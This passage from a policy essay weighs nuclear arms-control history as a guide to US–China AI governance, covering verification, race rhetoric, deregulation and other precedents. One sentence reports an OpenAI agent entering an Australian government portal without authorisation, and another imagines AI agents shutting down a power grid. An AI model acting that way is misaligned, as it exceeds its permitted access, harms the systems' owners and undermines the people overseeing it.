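The threshold would weaken with time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. If that continued, after three years about 1,100 chips could do what had taken 29,000. They would use about 1.5 megawatts, no more than a large hospital. A limit of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2025 as in 2010, but a limit on compute would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller buildings.

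Once a model exists, inspectors can do very little. A government could copy its weights to a secret site before the inspection, or download an open-weight model and adapt it for hacking. Existing chips might never appear in the register. Much of the improvement in recent models comes after the initial training, when developers have a model attempt many problems and reward its successes, and this work can look much like ordinary use by customers.

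Military AI would be the hardest to check. A software update could let a drone attack without waiting for a soldier's approval, and an inspector who examined the drone the day before would have seen nothing wrong. Countries might still agree to keep records of how each weapon chose its targets, which would help investigators after an attack. Such an agreement would be closer to how armies enforce the laws of war than to how the superpowers limited missiles.

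Inspection would also give away secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in a 2023 article that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then need more access to tell the two forms apart, and that access shows them more that is worth stealing. AI has both problems. An American inspector who could reconstruct how a Chinese model was trained would learn what its developer wanted to keep from American competitors.

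Inspections can expose a country's secrets. Nuclear negotiators faced a mild version of this problem, because a close look at a warhead reveals its design. They mostly counted missiles instead and did not check warheads in storage, so nuclear verification was never as complete as people now remember. Counting chips would be a similar compromise, but unlike missiles, chips also run a country's banks and hospitals.

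### How good are the chances?

Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of checking an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators had managed. To prepare, governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and would need to start with an incomplete system that they could extend quickly if they later wanted a treaty.

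Optimists can also point out that rivals can agree to limit weapons without first becoming friends. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour, where Soviet ships were docked. Less than three weeks later, he signed in Moscow the first US-Soviet agreements to limit missiles.

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, drew a much gloomier lesson from the Cold War. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that arms control fails when countries most need it, because the hostility that makes their weapons dangerous also stops them from agreeing, while countries friendly enough to agree don't need it. The Moscow signing is a problem for this argument, although Gray could answer that the missile freeze let both sides go on adding warheads.

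The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent for AI. It had no inspections, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Governments could cheat in much the same way on an AI treaty that had no inspections.

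Politics is currently a bigger obstacle than technology. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes. In the interview where he described the understanding on military decisions, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington issued its rule on rented chips in the same week. The two governments may well agree on warnings and on some uses that both already want to avoid, such as automatic nuclear launch. A cap on frontier training would require the United States to give up its lead or China to give up its chance to catch up, and neither government has offered to do so.

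### Is AI at 1946, 1963 or 1968?

The present situation resembles 1946 in some ways. There is an ambitious plan for international control, the leading power and its rival disagree about it, and each proposes what suits it. But in 1946 it was the leader, the United States, that proposed an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. Now the United States rejects global governance, while China wants the United Nations to take the lead and has founded its own organisation for AI cooperation. The American lead in AI is also only a matter of months, so Washington has less to give up than it had in 1946, and less time to bargain with it.

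Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and a nuclear test ban followed within weeks. Some people have compared the AI incident channel to this "red telephone", but so far the channel is only a sentence in two announcements, and there is no sign of a ban.

The AI race least resembles the nuclear race as it stood in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while its other members agreed not to acquire any. The superpowers could offer such unequal terms because they agreed that no more countries should get the bomb, and they could stop most countries from getting it. The United States and China are not jointly restricting AI in this way, since Chinese companies give away the kind of models that American companies would rather sell.

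If efforts to restrain AI have to be matched to a point in nuclear history, they are somewhere between 1946 and 1963, with a hotline planned but no equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. But the order of nuclear agreements depended on what each side could detect at the time and what had recently frightened it, so AI agreements need not follow the same order. States might agree on rules for how their armies use AI before they limit how much of it they have, which is the reverse of what happened with nuclear weapons.

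### Does agreement need a crisis first?

One reading of the nuclear record is that rivals accept restraint only once both are vulnerable. The Baruch Plan failed when only one side had the bomb, and limits became possible after each side could destroy the other and both leaders had nearly let that happen. The game between two states, in which restraint is stable only if both consider the danger high enough, supports this reading. American officials still talk about winning the AI race, and a government that expects to win has little reason to stop.

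This prediction may be right, but planning on it would be reckless. Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. American commanders had urged him to invade Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. On 27 October an American ship dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the submarine's captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

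An AI crisis might also be harder to end. Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles from Cuba, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. If a swarm of AI agents shut down a power grid, two rival governments might spend the first days arguing about which of them the agents belonged to.

Smaller scares have sometimes been enough to prompt talks. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public anger about fallout helped bring about the test ban talks that began in 1958. AI has had a few scares too. ChinaTechNews.com reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation in June 2026, and that a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over the risks of superintelligence. Trump at first dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy", and Chinese state media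 accused Amodei of fearmongering, but within weeks the American and Chinese governments had agreed on the incident channel. Fear was probably one of several reasons, since both leaders also wanted a successful summit.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes badly wrong. The history of the nuclear test ban supports their argument. Negotiators in Moscow were able to finish the treaty in ten days in July 1963 because diplomats and seismologists had already spent five years arguing about which explosions an outsider could detect.

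## What does treating AI like the bomb do to policy?

People who want American and Chinese officials to start talking before an AI crisis are drawing on nuclear history, and so are people who want a new Manhattan Project. That history can support almost opposite policies, so its influence depends on which parts people use.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

In her 2025 review, Hatz examined 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for papers and reports in English. A work qualified if it dealt mainly with the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without studying any nuclear case or theory closely, made no recommendations, or only called for existing law to cover particular AI weapons.

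She sorted the 43 by the problem they tried to solve:

| Problem | Nuclear history they studied | A lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early control of a new technology | From the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for international control | Start safety work early, because secrets leak and rivals stay close behind |
| International security | Arms races, deterrence, "Atoms for Peace" | Share the benefits of AI with states that regulate it, and keep chips from those that refuse |
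| Institutions and treaties | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), arms control | Let a few states have advanced AI, with rules on its use |
| Safety rules at home | Regulation of nuclear power | Make developers show that a risk is below an agreed threshold |

AI and nuclear technology differ, as Hatz acknowledges, and critics often say they differ too much for any of this to work. But Hatz found that researchers often use nuclear history in ways that don't require the two to be closely alike. They borrow its vocabulary, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did when they turned mutual assured destruction into mutual assured AI malfunction. They also use it as a warning. Most studies that consider an IAEA for AI focus on why a direct copy would fail, since the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules and software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

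Nuclear history also makes bold ideas more respectable. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to put atomic energy under international control, so a proposal for an international monopoly on AI chips is at least not the strangest thing anyone has put to a head of government. (Churchill's reaction was that Bohr ought to be locked up.)

Hatz makes a good case that the comparison helps researchers. But she selected people who had already found nuclear history worth using, so her work can't show how many others tried it and gave up. It also doesn't measure what happens when politicians use the comparison. A minister who mentions the Manhattan Project usually just wants more money and less delay, and doesn't have to examine the history as closely as a scholar explaining why the Baruch Plan failed.

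### Can talk of a race start one?

The most serious objection to the comparison is that it could become true because people act on it. Americans say that China is racing, so their government spends more and restricts exports. Chinese officials see this and speed up, which the Americans take as proof that they were right.

Rendall and colleagues write that China "may feel compelled" to race if the idea takes hold. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who concluded that the story of China racing towards superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier interest groups that had inside information and exaggerated foreign threats. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, saying the real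 race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

American officials now talk as if the AI race is a given. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on military AI that uses the phrase "In the AI arms race", followed by an instruction to make software parts easy to replace. Jackie Singh (2026) notes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the memorandum never argues that such a race exists. The Department of Energy posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. These examples show only how officials talk, and the Pentagon would probably want replaceable software parts even if it had no rivals.

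It is harder to find a case in which China sped up because of such talk. The best-documented Chinese reaction came after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that the match had been something like a Sputnik moment for officials, and China published its national AI plan in July 2017. China was responding to what an American-owned company had built, and American politicians' talk of a race had little to do with it.

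Timing can also make a policy look like a reply to a rival when it isn't. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised a trillion yuan (about $137 billion) over five years for the AI industry, two days after Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. A programme of that size takes more than two days to plan, so the bank had probably begun work on it before the Stargate launch.

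American policy has also been less consistent than the talk. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is surprising if it believes its survival depends on winning the race. When Washington tightened them, China retaliated with controls on minerals. So there is good evidence that each government responds to the other's actions, but still little evidence that talk alone can start a race. Talk could still matter indirectly, by making restrictions easier to pass.

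### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, focuses more on what people use the race to justify than on whether it is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this belief in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In March that year OpenAI warned the government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained about the burden of state laws. Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models.

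These examples show that people make the argument, but not that it works. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters had warned that China would otherwise win. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order described the country as being "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in the technology. The government gave the race as its reason, but it might well have acted anyway, since Trump had also signed an order that April to deregulate shower heads, which had no connection to the race.

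Abiri sees something similar in China. The government's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence for every service. The final version dropped this requirement but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri admits that his evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. Companies may simply have persuaded them that the draft was unworkable.

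His main argument is that the Regulation Sacrifice fails even if national security is all that matters. It works only if the leader can turn a temporary speedup into a lasting lead, if safety rules really slow companies down, and if being first adds more security than careless development removes. He cites figures from Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The MMLU figures exaggerate the change, because by then the best models were all near the top of the scale. But catch-up times measured in months are also evidence against a lasting lead.

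Cruz's side could turn this against Abiri by arguing that if China can copy any American model within months, American safety rules won't keep dangerous AI out of Chinese hands and might only hold back the country that obeys them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, similarly argues that China gains when everyone else slows down. Abiri's best answer is that some rules protect a country no matter who built the model. For example, if companies that make DNA to order have to check what they are making, the check works just as well against someone using a Chinese model as against someone using an American one.

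Nuclear history is a poor argument for deregulating AI. The United States regulates nuclear power more strictly than almost any other industry, and no American company can sell a reactor abroad without the government's permission. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated two of Anthropic's models rather like weapons and cut off foreigners' access to them overnight. People who want fewer rules therefore tend to cite the nuclear arms race and leave out the controls on nuclear technology. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Cruz's, arguing that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

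### Secrecy and crash programmes

Gibbons thinks that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, and that people have paid too little attention to the effects of the Manhattan Project framing. She wants the American government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. But a crash programme is meant to save time, often by limiting debate.

She does find one part of the comparison useful, because it shows how much can depend on one person's judgement. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might harm millions of people, though that harm would come later, through what users did with the model.

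The Manhattan Project shows how a crash programme can continue after its original purpose has gone. Allied investigators searched German laboratories in late 1944 and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos that December for that reason, but hardly anyone followed him. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused published surrender terms. General Groves held up the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. An opinion article on Common Dreams blames wartime secrecy for suppressing this kind of dissent.

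Several of the studies in Hatz's review also describe secrecy as harmful. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that it makes organisations deliberate badly and weakens the trust that cooperation needs. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that it failed to keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos. A secret AI project could therefore lose outside criticism and still be infiltrated by its rivals.

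So far the US government has invoked the Manhattan Project more than it has copied its methods. Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission mainly lets scientists use AI with the national laboratories' data and computers, and the government has publicly named its company partners. Congress has not created the AGI programme that its commission asked for in 2024. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear race.

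AI companies have become more secretive, but mostly for their own reasons. In March 2023 OpenAI refused to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had trained the model, citing competition and safety. The claim that the nuclear comparison leads to secrecy is therefore still mostly a prediction.

Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the comparison fails because AI runs on private greed and borrowed money, while the bomb came from a government project. He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Roosevelt could have stopped the project with an order, but a president who stopped AI development would also have to deal with investors, lenders and pension funds.

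Tooze, an economic historian, also worries that comparing AI to nuclear weapons comforts people, because everybody knows that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. That may be true of some readers, but it hardly describes the researchers who make the comparison because they fear extinction.

The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the Manhattan Project are talent and steady research funding, rather than haste and secrecy. An official who followed that advice would spend more on universities and might not build a secret laboratory.

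### Does any other precedent match the stakes?

Many defenders of the comparison point to the size of the danger. Hatz found that researchers often choose the nuclear case because they know of no better guide to a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than electricity. He cites the risk to whole systems, the need for coordination, and early years marked by brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

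In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) uses the atomic bomb to explain the behaviour of AI developers rather than that of states. Many employees of AI companies think superintelligence might destroy civilisation, yet they keep building it. He thinks the Manhattan Project physicists may be the only precedent, and finds that their reasons sound eerily like those of AI developers today.

Nuclear weapons are also the most thoroughly studied dangerous technology. Historians have had eighty years to study them and access to many American and Soviet archives. Nuclear strategists had to work out how to prevent a war fought with the technology, a problem electricity never posed, and they developed much of the theory of deterrence and inspection that people now apply to AI.

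The size of a danger is a poor guide to how to control it. Plutonium and smallpox could both kill millions of people, but knowing how to secure one is little help in securing the other. The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI named pandemics beside nuclear war, and biology is in some ways the closer match to AI, since a virus copies itself and a small laboratory can work on it. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a general-purpose technology needs a different kind of policy.

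Defenders of the comparison are right that nuclear history is worth studying for anyone who fears a catastrophe. But that doesn't make the NPT or the IAEA a good template, and Hatz, one of those defenders, doesn't say that it does.

### Nuclear weapons in Washington, nuclear energy in Beijing?

The New York Times column that drew this contrast cited American executives who talk as if they were in Oppenheimer's position and a US defence establishment determined to keep China from catching up. It argued that China was sharing its models to win friends abroad.

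The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, liked the comparison but called it not entirely precise. Its editorial pointed out that people manage the dangers of nuclear energy through common standards and regulation, and called for the same for AI. It also said that Washington would help a competitor by easing its restrictions but risk isolation by closing itself off. The newspaper denied that Chinese companies publish their models as a tactic. It cited the release of Kimi K3 as evidence of a belief in openness, though such releases also make commercial sense.

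Jacob Dreyer draws a similar contrast in a New York Times essay excerpted in The Week's *‘The Chinese appear so much more optimistic about AI than Americans’*. Americans want to create the most powerful technology ever, he writes, while China has a government-directed plan to put AI to work. This agrees with what the two governments have published, but it leaves out a good deal of what China does:

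- **Companies:** In April 2026 the Global Times ran an editorial about Beijing's decision to halt the acquisition of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that Meta had agreed to buy.
- **People:** China has told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.
- **Algorithms:** In 2020 China began to require licences for exporting the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, just as Trump was trying to force its sale.
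- **Weapons:** The Chinese armed forces buy AI for war and do not publish it.

A country that thought of AI only as a source of energy would have little reason to do these things. American practice doesn't fit the slogan either. The United States has offered China the H200 chip and promotes exports of American AI to almost every other country.

Comparing open-weight models to nuclear energy also makes them look better controlled than they are. A country that buys a reactor normally has to accept international inspectors, and Russia often takes back the spent fuel. Zhipu, by contrast, released GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on browsers, to anyone with an internet connection. India's 1974 explosion also shows how easily nuclear energy technology can be used to make weapons.

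The Global Times would have a much stronger case about China's attitude if Chinese companies took the lead and kept publishing their best models.

### Battleships, moon rockets and power stations

Policymakers could look to other rivalries and technologies for guidance. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before 1914, and the superpowers competed in space. Electricity spread without anything like a race between states.

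| | Naval race | Space race | Electrification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Germany had a modern battleship three years after Britain, and other countries bought theirs | The first American satellite followed Sputnik in four months, but no third country put a person in orbit until 2003 | Equipment sold widely within years, but factories took decades to make full use of it |
| Who benefited | Shipbuilders, and the navy with the larger budget | The winner's reputation, and later everyone who used satellites | Countries and companies that reorganised their work around it |
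| How the rivalry ended | Germany put its army first from 1912, and war came in 1914 | Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, and the rivals flew a joint mission in 1975 | It had no finish and no winner |

The naval race is a better match for military AI than its age suggests. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship was so much better than any other that it made Britain's large fleet of older battleships nearly obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. A new kind of AI model can reduce its maker's lead in the same way. Private companies also built many of the ships and sold some abroad, so Brazil, which could not build its own, had two by 1910.

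Companies also helped spread fear. H. H. Mulliner, who ran a British arms firm that was short of orders, kept warning his government that Germany was secretly expanding its capacity to make naval guns. In 1909 the British panicked about the number of ships Germany might soon have. Churchill, who had opposed a big increase, later recalled that the Admiralty had wanted six new ships, the economists had offered four, and they had compromised on eight. Germany then built far fewer than the British had feared. This case of alarm adding to a build-up is better documented than any yet known in AI, though Germany really was building a fleet to challenge Britain's.

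Of the three, that race has the most troubling ending, because war followed in 1914. Fear of the German fleet had helped push Britain towards France and Russia, though the battleships did not start the war, which began over Serbia. Kempkey and colleagues note that war tends to be much more likely when established rivals are in an arms race. They think competition over AI could make war between great powers somewhat more likely, but call the effect uncertain and possibly modest.

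American officials often talk about AI as if it were the space race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 fits the space race precedent well, and a study in Hatz's review suggests that the desire for prestige may drive the United States and China as it drove the superpowers. But countries can download some AI models, which they could not do with a moon rocket. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* agrees with Arbel and Tokson that AI has no finish line, and puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months.

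Electrification is the best guide to who gains from using AI. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919, but much of the benefit came only when owners rearranged their factories around them. The United Arab Emirates fits this pattern, with high AI use but no leading frontier model, as does China's emphasis on adoption. An official following this precedent would worry more about power supplies and training than about who had the best model.

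Electricity is a worse guide to who makes AI. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months, which is longer than the Asia Society's figure but still short. No country ever controlled the supply of generators as tightly as a few companies now control advanced chips. An AI system might also break into other systems, a risk that power stations in 1900 did not pose.

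Sam Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute, thinks the choice of precedent depends on whether AI will become a "super weapon" more important than the bomb, and whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival like the Second World War or in something more like the Cold War. Getting the bomb after Germany could have been fatal in the Second World War, but getting it second, third or fourth may have mattered much less during the Cold War. If today's rivalry is more like the Cold War, there may be less reason to cut corners on safety to save a few months.
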